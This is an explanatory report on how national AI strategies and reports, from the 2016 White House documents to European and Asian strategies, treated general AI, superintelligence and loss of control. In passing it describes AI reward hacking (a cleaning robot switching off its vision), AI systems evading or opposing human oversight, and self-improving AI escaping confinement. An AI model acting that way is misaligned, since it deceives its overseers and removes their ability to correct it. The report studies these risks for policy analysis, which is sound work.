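# How national AI strategies treated general AI, and what changed after 2022

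## National AI strategies and the terms they use for general AI

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out its aims and planned measures for artificial intelligence (AI). Canada and Finland had strategies by 2017, and Japan, France, Germany and the United Kingdom followed in 2018. *An overview of national AI strategies and policies* (Galindo, Perset and Sheeka, 2021) reports that by 2021 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, had gathered more than 620 AI policies from over 60 countries. More than half of the strategies that governments adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), though many African countries still have none.

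The early strategies mostly concern AI for particular jobs in transport, energy, health care and farming. Few mention general AI, meaning AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, and many of those that mention it then set it aside. From 2023, several governments began to write about catastrophe and about losing control of AI. How much changed beyond the wording depends on the type of document and on what a few ambiguous terms mean in it.

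### Who writes a strategy, and what it binds

Responsibility for a national AI strategy usually falls to a ministry of communications, of economics or finance, or of education and science. Estonia's Ministry of Economic Affairs and Communications wrote the Estonian strategy. France instead runs its AI policy from the prime minister's office, and Singapore set up a National AI Office. Galindo and colleagues found that drafters consult others most often through expert groups and workshops. The choice of ministry and experts therefore probably considerably affects whether a strategy mentions general AI.

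A strategy is a statement of intent. A court will not normally order a government to carry one out, and the next government can drop it. Its promises take effect through other acts, such as a budget vote, a law or an instruction to an agency. An OECD (2026) self-assessment questionnaire for governments asks separately whether the country has a strategy, whether the strategy sets responsibilities, timelines and monitoring, and whether it has a multi-year budget or something equivalent. A government can truthfully answer yes to the first question and no to the other two. For the same reason, Stanford HAI treats its map of national strategies as a record of intent rather than progress.

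Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, looked for gaps between the strategies' aims and the measures supporting them. The more coherent strategies matched aims about economic competitiveness with money for innovation. Aims about ethics often had no matching rules. The sample is small, and its size is given only as "15-20" strategies, but the pattern may also apply to general AI, since a strategy can easily warn about it without including any measures to address it. Whether a government can act on such a warning depends on its policy capacity, meaning its expert staff, money, access to models, legal powers and monitoring.

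Four other kinds of document sit close to strategies, and people often confuse them.

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the US president that requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action. An order binds agencies, but it can be short-lived because a later president can revoke it. Donald Trump's order of January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) gave senior officials 180 days to write a strategy, the AI Action Plan, which the White House published that July. Trump also used the order to rescind earlier AI directives.

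A white paper sets out a government's proposals, usually for comment before any legislation. A commission report gives advice from people appointed by a government or legislature, and ministers may ignore it. Strategies often start with one of these papers, so a passage on general AI can appear in the paper and then be left out of the strategy.

A statute differs from a strategy in its legal force. A legislature passes it, courts enforce it, and it can bind companies as well as officials. It remains in effect until the legislature changes it. Japan, South Korea and Italy have each passed a national AI law, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

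### Narrow, general and general-purpose

Narrow AI is built for a specific task, such as translation or image recognition. Some governments call this "weak AI" and call general AI "strong AI". General AI is also known as artificial general intelligence (AGI). The words "full range" in the definition of general AI exclude a program that outdoes every mathematician but cannot plan a project or learn an unfamiliar job.

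Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the ordinary usage that Giella (2026) describes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Since September 2026, however, the US government has used "Super Intelligence", capitalized and written as two words, as its name for everything that US law defines as AI. The statutory definition, reproduced in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set, which would include a spam filter.

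"General-purpose AI model" is the name of a legal category, best known from the European Union's AI Act, for models that can do many different tasks. The term does not imply human-level ability. Scientists also use "general-purpose AI" for systems that are clearly not equal to a human mind. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is an assessment by over 100 experts that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. It applies the term to AlphaFold 3, a system that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact.

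The opposite mistake, taking general-purpose AI to mean general AI, is just as easy to make. *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology site heise online, says the same assessment examines the risks of "general AI" and explains general-purpose AI as systems of "general artificial intelligence". Readers could conclude that the experts had studied machines with the full range of human abilities. The terms are even easier to confuse in Chinese, where *tongyong* can mean both "general" and "general-purpose".

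Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model from 2023 is ordinary today. To cover frontier models, legislators often use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

### Catastrophic risk and loss of control

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass casualties. Existential risk is the extreme case, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its prospects. Neither requires general AI. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. In that scenario a person causes the harm, and the model only has to provide good enough instruction.

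Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when there is no clear path to regaining control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) set a much lower threshold in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, defining it as the point at which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour. However, they limit their study to systems that seek power and resist correction.

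Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. In the passive form, people hand over more and more decisions, because competitors do or because the systems seem trustworthy, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to supervise. Uuk and colleagues also describe a scale, due to Stix and others, that runs from "deviation" (little harm, easily stopped) through "bounded" loss of control (severe harm that people can still interrupt) to "strict" loss of control (severe and lasting harm). A minister who warns of losing control might mean any of these, and they require different policies. For example, laboratory tests for deceptive behaviour are relevant to active loss of control but do little to help when a civil service has stopped checking its software.

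### Five ways to treat general AI

Official documents treat general AI in five ways. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Invented sentence | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Machine learning will cut waiting times in hospitals and ports." | Silence | The authors never raise general AI, here or elsewhere in the document. |
| "This plan covers systems built for particular tasks; general AI is outside its scope." | Exclusion | The authors name general AI and leave it out. |
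| "Machines may one day match human intelligence, but that prospect should not shape policy now." | Deferral | The authors grant that the subject may matter and postpone it. |
| "Advanced AI could escape human control, and the government takes this danger seriously." | Acknowledgement | The authors treat the risk as a present concern but create nothing. |
| "Developers must test their most capable models for the ability to evade human control and send the ministry the results." | Operative provision | The authors create a duty. |

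An operative provision can also create a budget, a body or a power. Even a minor requirement counts, such as "The ministry shall report to parliament each year on progress towards general AI", because it obliges the ministry to produce a report. "The government will consider whether superintelligence calls for a new agency" is only an acknowledgement, because it does not create an agency.

The sentence about testing imposes a duty on developers if it is in a statute, but in a white paper it is a proposal that only acknowledges the issue until enacted.

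Exclusion and deferral look alike. An exclusion limits what one document covers, and another office may be working on the rest, whereas a deferral rests on a judgement about timing that events can prove wrong. Some passages mix categories. A sentence such as "Human-level AI is decades away, but the research council will spend five million a year on making it safe" contains both a deferral and a budget. Classifying it only as a deferral would miss the budget, which is the part that adds to policy capacity.

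### Why counting words misleads

Counting how often "AGI" or "superintelligence" appears in each strategy is an unreliable way to compare them, because the count can overstate or understate how much attention a strategy gives to general AI.

A text can regulate highly capable models without mentioning general AI. For example, a law could require anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to show that people can shut it down. It would score zero in a count of mentions, but it would regulate these models more directly than a long document that only expresses concern about them. Similarly, the EU's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, a voluntary guide to meeting duties under the AI Act, lists loss of control among four systemic risks that developers of the most capable models are to assess, whether or not those models count as general AI.

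We might even expect good rules to score low. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that policy makers should not use the term "artificial intelligence" to define what a regulation covers, because existing definitions include harmless things, such as game-playing programs, and are too vague for people to know whether the regulation applies to them. Schuett recommends that lawmakers start with the risk they want to reduce and name its causes, which might be a technical approach such as reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty), an application such as facial recognition, or a capability such as physically interacting with the environment. Rules written this way would contain few fashionable terms.

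High scores also mislead. A strategy that excludes superintelligence in three chapters scores three. Under the American renaming, a routine notice about mail-sorting software can contain "Super Intelligence" in every paragraph without regulating anything. Other phrases have more than one meaning. Galindo and colleagues call AI a "general-purpose technology", an economist's term for inventions like electricity that spread through every industry, and a search for "general-purpose" will pick that up. "Systemic risk" in EU law concerns large-scale harm from the most capable models, whereas Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of widespread adoption, on jobs for example.

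Counting terms finds relevant passages quickly. If no relevant term appears in a short plan, in any spelling and in the original language, it is fair to guess that the plan does not discuss general AI. Someone then has to read the text. The editors of AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, read documents and tag them by theme. They gave AGORA's entry for President Biden's main AI order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), nine tags for kinds of risk and 22 for methods of governance. The tags are subject to review by a second editor because careful readers can disagree about whether a sentence creates a duty.

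### What AI could do in 2016, 2022 and 2026

It is only fair to judge a strategy by what its writers could have known. In 2016 the most famous AI system was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March and could only play Go. Other programs labelled photographs and translated text tolerably, but none could write working software from a simple request. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which wrote fluent prose on almost any subject. Yet the leading systems at the time could not reliably pass licensing exams in law and medicine, write working software from simple prompts, or match experts on PhD-level science questions. By February 2026, Bengio and colleagues noted, leading systems did all of these things, and AI agents (systems that act with little supervision) reliably completed some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. As of December 2026,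 agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

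## The 2016 White House reports and the case for setting superintelligence aside

In October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the White House published two reports on AI. The main one, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), surveys the technology and makes 23 recommendations. It came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US executive branch. The companion volume, *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), sets priorities for federally funded research.

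About a page of the main report concerns machines more intelligent than people. The council concluded that long-term worries about them "should have little impact on current policy". This deferral is useful to study because the council gave its reasons.

### How the council prepared the report

The Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence, which the administration had set up in May 2016, wrote the main report. Its members came from seven White House offices and 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA, NASA and the Social Security Administration. Part of its job was to watch for "important technology milestones in the development of AI". Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist then serving as deputy US chief technology officer, co-chaired it with Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

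Between late May and early July, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops, in Seattle, Washington, D.C., Palo Alto, Pittsburgh and New York. More than 2,000 people attended in person. The Pittsburgh workshop covered safety and control. OSTP also published a request for information and received 161 responses.

Respondents disagreed sharply about superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on keeping very capable AI safe, reprinted some of their comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. It chose comments on safety and long-term outcomes, so the selection does not show how common each view was. The US Chamber of Commerce wrote that people who fear rogue AI assume machines can acquire a will of their own. Nate Soares of MIRI worried instead about a machine that pursues its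 programmed goals "all too well" when those goals are not quite what its designers intended. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wanted to leave doomsday scenarios to novelists and school debating clubs. A respondent from Boeing thought general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences".

There was more agreement about regulation. The council reported that commenters generally thought broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at that time. Soares also advised against it and asked for research on safety and control instead.

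### The argument

The council called general AI a "notional future AI system". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A "broad chasm" separates narrow AI from general AI, and decades of attempts to cross it by extending narrow systems have made little headway.
2. Private-sector experts agree that general AI is at least decades away.
3. In the near to medium term, the right policies are "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears about superintelligence are justified.
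4. The best way to build capacity for the speculative risks is to work on risks that already exist, in security, privacy and safety, while funding research on longer-term capabilities.
5. Therefore, concerns about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

The fear is of an "intelligence explosion", also called the singularity, in which AI systems design better AI systems until machines are far more intelligent than people. Humans might then be "no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The council contrasted this with a "more positive view", which it attributed to many researchers, of helpful systems designed to operate safely. The two views are largely compatible, since the first describes what might happen if the designers fail and the second assumes that they succeed.

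The council wrote that prudence called for some attention to superintelligence, but that the subject should not be "the main driver of public policy for AI". That is a weaker conclusion than "little impact", because a subject can be far from the main driver of policy and still justify a team and a budget.

### Was general AI decades away?

The council had good grounds for describing a chasm between narrow and general AI. It wrote in the research plan that using AlphaGo on a wider range of problems would have taken "a significant re-engineering effort". It added in a footnote to the main report that each application of narrow AI seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could simply generalize a single solution.

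Yet two pages later the council described machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems". Deep learning, a family of machine learning techniques that use many-layered networks, had recently produced the best results in image recognition, speech recognition and Go. In one image recognition contest the lowest error rate fell from 26 percent in 2011 to 3.5 percent in 2015, below the human rate of 5 percent. In the research plan the council listed six tasks at which AI had overtaken people since 1997, four of them in 2013 or later, and noted that the pace seemed to be increasing. The methods for training AI systems were becoming more general, even though each trained system was still narrow. In any case, the size of the gap between narrow and general AI was poor evidence of how long it would take to close.

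The council relied on experts for its timeline. It reported a "current consensus" that general AI would not arrive for at least decades, and its cover letter called human-level general intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years. But the footnote to the sentence about consensus gives the range of expert opinion as "from 2030 to centuries from now". Since 2030 was only 14 years away, some of those experts disagreed with the sentence the footnote was supposed to support. A few dissenters would not rule out a consensus, but the footnote does not give the number of experts who held each view. Most of it is about past over-optimism, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within a decade, which took 40 years.

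A survey that the council cited later in the report is even harder to reconcile with the cover letter. Half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level general AI at least 50 percent likely by 2040. If one of them put the chance at exactly 50 percent and spread it evenly over the 24 years, the chance of general AI by 2036 would be about 42 percent. If the yearly chance instead started near zero and rose steadily, it would be about 35 percent. To get down to 10 percent, the researcher would have to put four-fifths of the probability in the last four years. The council fairly called the survey's predictions "highly uncertain", and a single survey does not establish a consensus, but the council needed better support for calling general AI "very unlikely".

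The poor record of forecasters does not support setting superintelligence aside. The council cited a review that found technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. It also cited a study of 95 AI predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which put general AI within the next 20 years. Both findings are reasons to doubt a researcher who promises general AI by 2030, but the first is an equally good reason to doubt one who rules it out before 2036. The council also noted that the pace of progress since about 2010 had surprised AI experts, so the most recent errors were underestimates.

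The council gave a more accurate summary in the research plan, writing that there was "no general consensus" but that most AI researchers thought general AI was still decades away. Professional societies had told OSTP much the same. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about "superintelligent AI" as the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had described it in his book *Superintelligence*. A special interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery considered such systems decades away and perhaps unattainable.

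AAAI's statement deserves some caution, however. It appears again among the responses in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), a collection from the federal programme that coordinates computing research. Two years later, AAAI still called Bostrom's book "recent" and described the media coverage as that of "the past year", so it had apparently copied the passage without revisiting it.

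The council also doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. Felten, a self-described "Singularity skeptic", set out similar doubts in early 2018 in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP. Felten argued that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. In the next post, Felten found it plausible that machine design would show diminishing returns, as chess does, and put the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments to the first post that human output has grown faster than exponentially over the long run. Annual population growth, for example, rose from 0.001 percent to 1 percent.

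This dispute matters less to the council's conclusion than it might seem. The council suggested that machine intelligence might increase gradually instead of explosively, "even after surpassing human intelligence". People would then have more time to prepare, but they would still have to control machines more intelligent than themselves.

### Would the same policies serve either way?

The argument depends mostly on the claim about policy. If the best near-term policies are the same whether or not the fears are justified, the advice is good even if the forecasts are badly wrong, and a government does not need to know who is right or when general AI will arrive.

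The council did not spell out why the policies would be the same. Long timelines were presumably part of the reason, but a government can put off preparing for a distant danger only if the preparations will take less time than remains. If general AI is 30 years away and a method of keeping it under control takes 10 years to develop, the government can wait 20 years before starting, but if the method takes 35 years, work should have started five years ago.

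The council's evidence suggests that the preparations could be slow. Researchers had told officials that major advances in computer science often take 15 years or more to move from the laboratory to mature industrial use. In the research plan, the council traced deep learning back to the 1960s and counted 30 years of further research before it produced useful results. If safety research takes as long, a government would need roughly "decades" of notice.

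The case for waiting also depends on the government's options staying open. In MIRI's submission, Soares urged policymakers to discourage a race between AI designers by giving them incentives to cooperate. This is probably easier to do before a race starts.

The phrase "almost exactly the same" allows for exceptions, and at least two are large. One is research on how to manage very capable AI, which the council recommended. A government that thought the fears baseless would have little reason to spend much on it. The other is research that makes AI more capable. The council wanted a steady increase in spending on basic AI research, and it quoted the president's chief economist, Jason Furman, whose biggest worry about AI was that there was not enough of it. More spending is a sensible way to raise economic growth if the fears are unjustified, but if they are justified, whether it is wise depends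 on whether safety research keeps up.

There was nevertheless good evidence for the claim in 2016, at least for research topics. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied long-term risks, sent OSTP a list of four "shovel ready" topics. Two of them, scalable oversight and reward hacking, also appear in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a paper by Dario Amodei and others that the council quoted at length. The paper illustrates both with a cleaning robot. Scalable oversight means checking the robot's work when people can inspect only a little of it. An example of reward hacking is a robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess and switches off its vision. Any company that sells cleaning robots would want to solve these problems, whatever it thought about superintelligence.

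Those sceptical of superintelligence and those worried about it also agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. AAAI called safety research urgent and proposed that the government consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them. MIRI, which took superintelligence as seriously as any respondent, called the council's report "very promising" and its recommendations on general AI "reasonable".

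They agreed much less about public oversight. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, who had written the book *Super-Intelligent Machines*, objected to the council's reporting of comparisons between AI and mobile computing. Hibbard thought AI was better compared to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. Hibbard also thought the council made only weak recommendations on transparency because it underestimated AI's impact. One of them concerned AI systems that state and local governments buy with federal grants. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and means of all advanced AI systems, and wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI around the world, much as it does nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

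A programme like that would be very hard to justify for a technology comparable to the smartphone. Hibbard therefore provides an imperfect counterexample to the claim that the policies are the same, because some of the reasons given, such as mass unemployment, do not require superintelligence. The laws that governments later passed for frontier models are a harder test of the claim.

Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at Edinburgh, agreed with the council that immediate actions should be the same whether or not the singularity occurs. In *Review of "Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence"* (2017), he wrote that the report "wisely ignores" concerns about the singularity. "Ignores" is too strong, since the council discussed it and recommended monitoring. Bundy also thought the council should have done more to explain to the public the difference between narrow and general AI. Every intelligent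 creature that people had met before AI had general intelligence, so they naturally assume that a machine able to play world-class Go could at least cope with driving a car.

### What work on present risks can teach

The council's advice to build capacity by tackling present risks was partly right. An agency that hires AI experts to regulate cars and drones will still have them if less familiar risks emerge, and the council recommended that regulators recruit such experts at senior level. It also wanted AI to become a mature engineering discipline, like aircraft design, with established ways of proving that a system is safe. However, it addressed that recommendation to AI and safety professionals and their societies, and did not assign the task to any agency.

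Other lessons may not carry over to general AI. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Pittsburgh workshop that extensive testing was the most effective protection against unintended outcomes. He said developers should make a long list of bad outcomes and create tests for each. This works if people can foresee the outcomes and if a failed test does little damage. Andrew Critch of MIRI doubted that either would hold for general AI, which might find "clever" ways around its designers' constraints. He warned against a "try-it-and-see" approach to the final development of superintelligent machines and wanted researchers to start on a theory that would let them reason about such a machine before anyone switched it on.

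A government could become very good at enforcing privacy law without getting any closer to that theory. The council would presumably reply that it had also asked for long-term research. But then the value of the advice to concentrate on present risks depends on how well that research is funded.

### Watching for milestones

The council's advice covered only the near to medium term, so the government needed a way to tell when that period was ending. President Obama relied on the same idea in a *Wired* interview that MIRI quotes. He saw "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence and expected that, if it came in three or five decades, future generations would "be able to see it coming and figure it out".

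The council had asked researchers how the government could recognize that general AI was approaching. They gave three kinds of answer:

- A single system succeeds at broader and less structured tasks. An example would be a robot that does the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person.
- One method replaces several. AI then relied on separate approaches for different kinds of application, and progress would consist in unifying them.
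- Researchers solve a specific technical problem, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it has learned to new tasks. Training a model to translate English into Spanish might help it to learn Chinese-to-French translation, or to write poetry in Russian, much more quickly.

The council recommended that its subcommittee "report regularly to senior Administration leadership" on the state of AI, especially on milestones. The subcommittee should also update its list of milestones as knowledge advanced and consider reporting to the public "when appropriate". The council also recommended that the government monitor AI in other countries and that industry keep the government informed, including about milestones it expected to reach soon. For forecasting, the council suggested surveying experts repeatedly, using prediction markets, and analyzing publications and patents.

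This was a sensible start, and it makes the deferral much easier to defend. It also helped that the milestones were varied, because the researchers disagreed about the route to general AI. By 2022 ChatGPT could translate between many languages and write poetry in several, but no robot could take over a household's cleaning, so an official who watched only for the robot would have missed the progress in language.

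But the council attached no policy to any milestone, so if the subcommittee had reported that researchers had solved transfer learning, nobody would have been obliged to act. The scheme also depended on companies volunteering information. The council warned that monitoring might become harder if competition made commercial laboratories more secretive, but it proposed no power to require disclosure. The administration that was to receive the reports had three months left in office.

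### Self-improving machines in the research plan

The council was more specific about long-term risk in the research plan. Lynne Parker of the National Science Foundation and Jason Matheny, director of the intelligence agencies' advanced research office, led the task force that wrote it. In one heading, the council called for research on "general-purpose artificial intelligence", meaning general AI rather than the legal category that the EU later created. The council treated general AI as a long-term research goal. It saw the field as being in the early stages of a possible "third wave" of work on systems that could explain their results and generalize from one task to another.

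The plan's chapter on safety includes the problem that Soares had described. The council called it "goal misspecification", meaning that the goals programmers give a system may not match the goals they intended, because human aims are difficult to translate into computer instructions. A section on long-term safety covers "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself. The council thought AI systems might eventually be capable of this and called for research on four safeguards. The first was designs in which a system checks that its behaviour remains consistent with its designers' original goals. The second was confinement, so that a system could not get out while people were still evaluating it. The other two were value learning, in which a system infers what its users want, and values that a system provably could not alter when it rewrote its own code.

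The council cited a survey of responses to "catastrophic AGI risk" among its sources for this chapter, but its main report had described superintelligent machines escaping human control as a long-standing subject of science fiction. The two documents are consistent, because the main report also recommends long-term research, but someone who read only that report would have had little idea how far the research was meant to go.

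The passage on self-improvement is more an acknowledgement than a requirement. The council explained that the plan did not set research agendas for individual agencies, which would keep following their own missions and budgets. An agency could therefore comply with the plan without spending anything on confinement or value learning.

### The House of Commons committee

The British House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) on 12 October 2016, the same date as the cover letter of the main White House report. The committee had begun its inquiry after the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. It received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind. The list of written evidence in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) includes a joint submission from the Future of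 Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two other organizations concerned with extreme risks.

The committee described existing AI as "narrow and specific", as the Americans had, and observed that nobody had yet developed general AI. It endorsed no forecast, but recorded a continuing debate about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible at all. It also quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake ever". In the press release, reprinted in Wired-Gov's *Government thinking on AI and robotics needs reboot* (2016), the interim chair, Tania Mathias, said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots of *Star Wars*.

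The committee proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to identify principles for governing the development and use of AI, advise the government and encourage public debate. The case for the commission did not depend on when general AI would arrive. Its remit was broad enough that its members could have taken up the subject whenever the evidence seemed to warrant it.

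## Strategies that left general AI out, 2017 to 2020

The White House council of 2016 had given reasons for setting superintelligence aside, but most governments outside China that wrote AI strategies over the next four years either did not mention general AI or dismissed it in a sentence or two, often in a box of definitions. A few European and American texts kept the subject open, though the wording of the European ones became weaker between draft and final version.

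### Silence in Canada, Japan and the White House

In March 2017 the Canadian government put C$125 million into a Pan-Canadian AI Strategy and asked CIFAR, a research organization, to run it. The money went to research chairs and to institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. The Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report* describes these measures as ways to raise Canada's profile in AI research and training. A funding programme like this has little room for views about general AI, so their absence is weak evidence of what Canadian officials thought.

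Japan's omission of general AI is more revealing because its strategy did describe a long-term future. The Artificial Intelligence Technology Strategy, also from March 2017, sets out a three-phase road map for industry. Companies first use AI within separate fields, then more widely across them, and finally in services that link many fields. The phases are defined by how widely people use AI, and none depends on how capable it becomes.

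President Trump's executive order of February 2019, "Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", committed the government to keeping the country's scientific, technological and economic lead. It called on agencies to give the public more access to government data and models. It also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agencies' draft rules, to write guidance on regulating AI, and general AI first came up in that guidance.

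### Exclusion in Germany, Britain and the United States

Germany's research, economy and labour ministries wrote the federal government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018). It includes a box of definitions that divides AI researchers into two groups, "strong" and "weak", matching the usual distinction between general and narrow AI. The government based its strategy on "the 'weak' approach" and listed five fields: automated proof, expert systems, pattern recognition, robotics, and interaction between people and machines.

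The German government gave no reason for the choice in that passage. It excluded strong AI rather than deferring it, since it took no position on when the technology might arrive or whether it would be dangerous. But a ministry cannot choose between strong and weak AI as it can between solar and nuclear power, because the two can share methods. Machine learning, which the government listed under pattern recognition, was also the main method of the companies trying to build general AI. Germany could decide not to pursue strong AI, but others might still build it, possibly with methods on Germany's own list.

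*AI in the UK* (2018), by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, also excludes general AI, but explains why. The committee used "artificial intelligence" to mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise, because narrow systems had made so much progress and would probably affect people most. It said there had been "little to no progress" on general AI, citing one of the 223 written submissions it received, from the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. Its summary described the real opportunities and risks of AI as "far more mundane, yet still pressing" than superintelligent machines.

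"Little to no progress" was a defensible judgement in early 2018, but there was some evidence against it. Eight members of the committee had visited DeepMind in September 2017, and their note of the visit lists "the world's first general purpose learning machine" among the company's objectives. That December, DeepMind published AlphaZero, which used one method to reach the highest level at chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess). *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018), a survey of research on making general AI safe, took AlphaZero as one sign of a trend towards greater generality. Three board games are a very small part of what people can do, so the committee was right that general AI was far off, but its suggestion that there was no movement towards it was less well supported.

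The American exclusion is the most explicit. Vought (2020), in *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a draft that OMB published in January 2020, told agencies to focus on narrow AI and put "more theoretical applications of 'strong' or 'general' AI" beyond its scope. The draft covers three possibilities under that heading:

- AI that may be sentient or conscious;
- AI that performs at least as well as a person across a wide variety of activities;
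- AI that can improve its own general cognitive abilities to human level or beyond.

Only the second is general AI in the usual sense. Sentience is separate, because a machine could outperform people at every task without having any experiences. Grouping the two together probably made general AI look more like a philosophical puzzle than something regulators might one day face.

The final memorandum, which Vought signed on 17 November 2020, still "focuses on" narrow AI, but its paragraph on scope no longer contains the sentence excluding strong and general AI. Agencies could therefore no longer cite the memorandum as ruling the subject out, though they had little encouragement to take it up. Vought told them to avoid "a precautionary approach" that held AI to an impossibly high standard, and spoke well of narrow rules for "specific and identifiable risks". Dangers from machines that do not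 yet exist will rarely be specific and identifiable. The guidance did ask agencies to re-examine their assumptions about risk at appropriate intervals.

The German strategy and the American draft both divide AI into systems for particular tasks and systems that match human abilities in general, which leaves no place for a system that does many things moderately well. OpenAI released such a system, the language model GPT-3, in mid-2020, between the two versions of the American guidance. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. It did not fit the guidance's description of narrow AI, which had to be "domain-specific", and it was far below human level overall. The later legal category of general-purpose AI models was designed for systems of this sort.

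### "Myth" and distance in France and India

In September 2017 the French prime minister asked Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, to lead a six-month mission on AI. In March 2018 President Macron launched a national strategy based on the mission's report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence*. In the report, Villani (2018) wrote of "the myth of Singularity" and called talk of existential threats "purely speculative". In the same passage he turned to the "everyday" algorithms that select people's news and affect their access to jobs and credit.

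An accompanying explainer, the Villani mission's *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2018), gives the reason that strong AI was "highly unlikely anytime soon", and suggests that doubtful readers try a short discussion with the most advanced chatbot. In 2018 that would have convinced most people. Unusually for these documents, anyone could repeat the test. Less than five years later, ChatGPT gave a very different result. Fluent conversation does not show that a machine has general intelligence, but after 2022 strategies could no longer cite chatbots' poor conversation as evidence that general AI was remote.

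Villani also had a political reason. He thought that some of the most prominent people in AI were promoting these ideas, and that Californian thinking dominated the field. In his view, France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects and risked having to accept a vision shaped by foreign companies. Bareis and Katzenbach (2018), who analysed the language of national AI strategies, found that the French report presents AI as a public good, with the state in a leading role. A French government had good reason to worry about its independence, but the fact that Californians were promoting a prediction is poor evidence that it was false.

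France had reasons for more caution. In the foreword, Villani admitted that he had "deeply underestimated" the impact of AI in the 1990s and had been surprised by its progress in the 2010s. An earlier parliamentary report, which the French Senate summarized in English, had discussed the singularity and transhumanism alongside bias, liability and jobs.

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, published a discussion paper, "National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence", in June 2018. The paper explained narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence, reported that most experts thought general AI was a long way off, and then discussed health care, farming, education, cities and transport. NITI Aayog implied that general AI could wait, but never argued that being far off made it irrelevant to policy.

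### The texts that kept the subject open

The European Parliament came closest to an early warning. In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, the member responsible for its report on robotics, circulated a draft which stated that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. According to the draft, unless people prepared for this, it could threaten their ability to control AI and even the survival of the species. The resolution that Parliament adopted in February 2017 omitted the references to control and survival, and stated only that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity".

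The sentence about surpassing human capacity is a very weak acknowledgement, because it is in a recital, the part of a resolution that gives background, and Parliament's requests to the European Commission, the EU's executive, were about other matters. These included liability for damage by robots, a register of advanced robots and a possible European agency for robotics and AI.

A similar dispute took place in the High-Level Expert Group on AI. The Commission had appointed its 52 members in 2018 from companies, universities and civil society. The group's draft ethics guidelines, published that December, included a section on critical concerns. One passage covered longer-term possibilities, including conscious machines and general AI that improves itself without supervision. It described their probability as perhaps very small and the potential harm as very high. The members said they had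 not agreed on the section and asked the public to comment.

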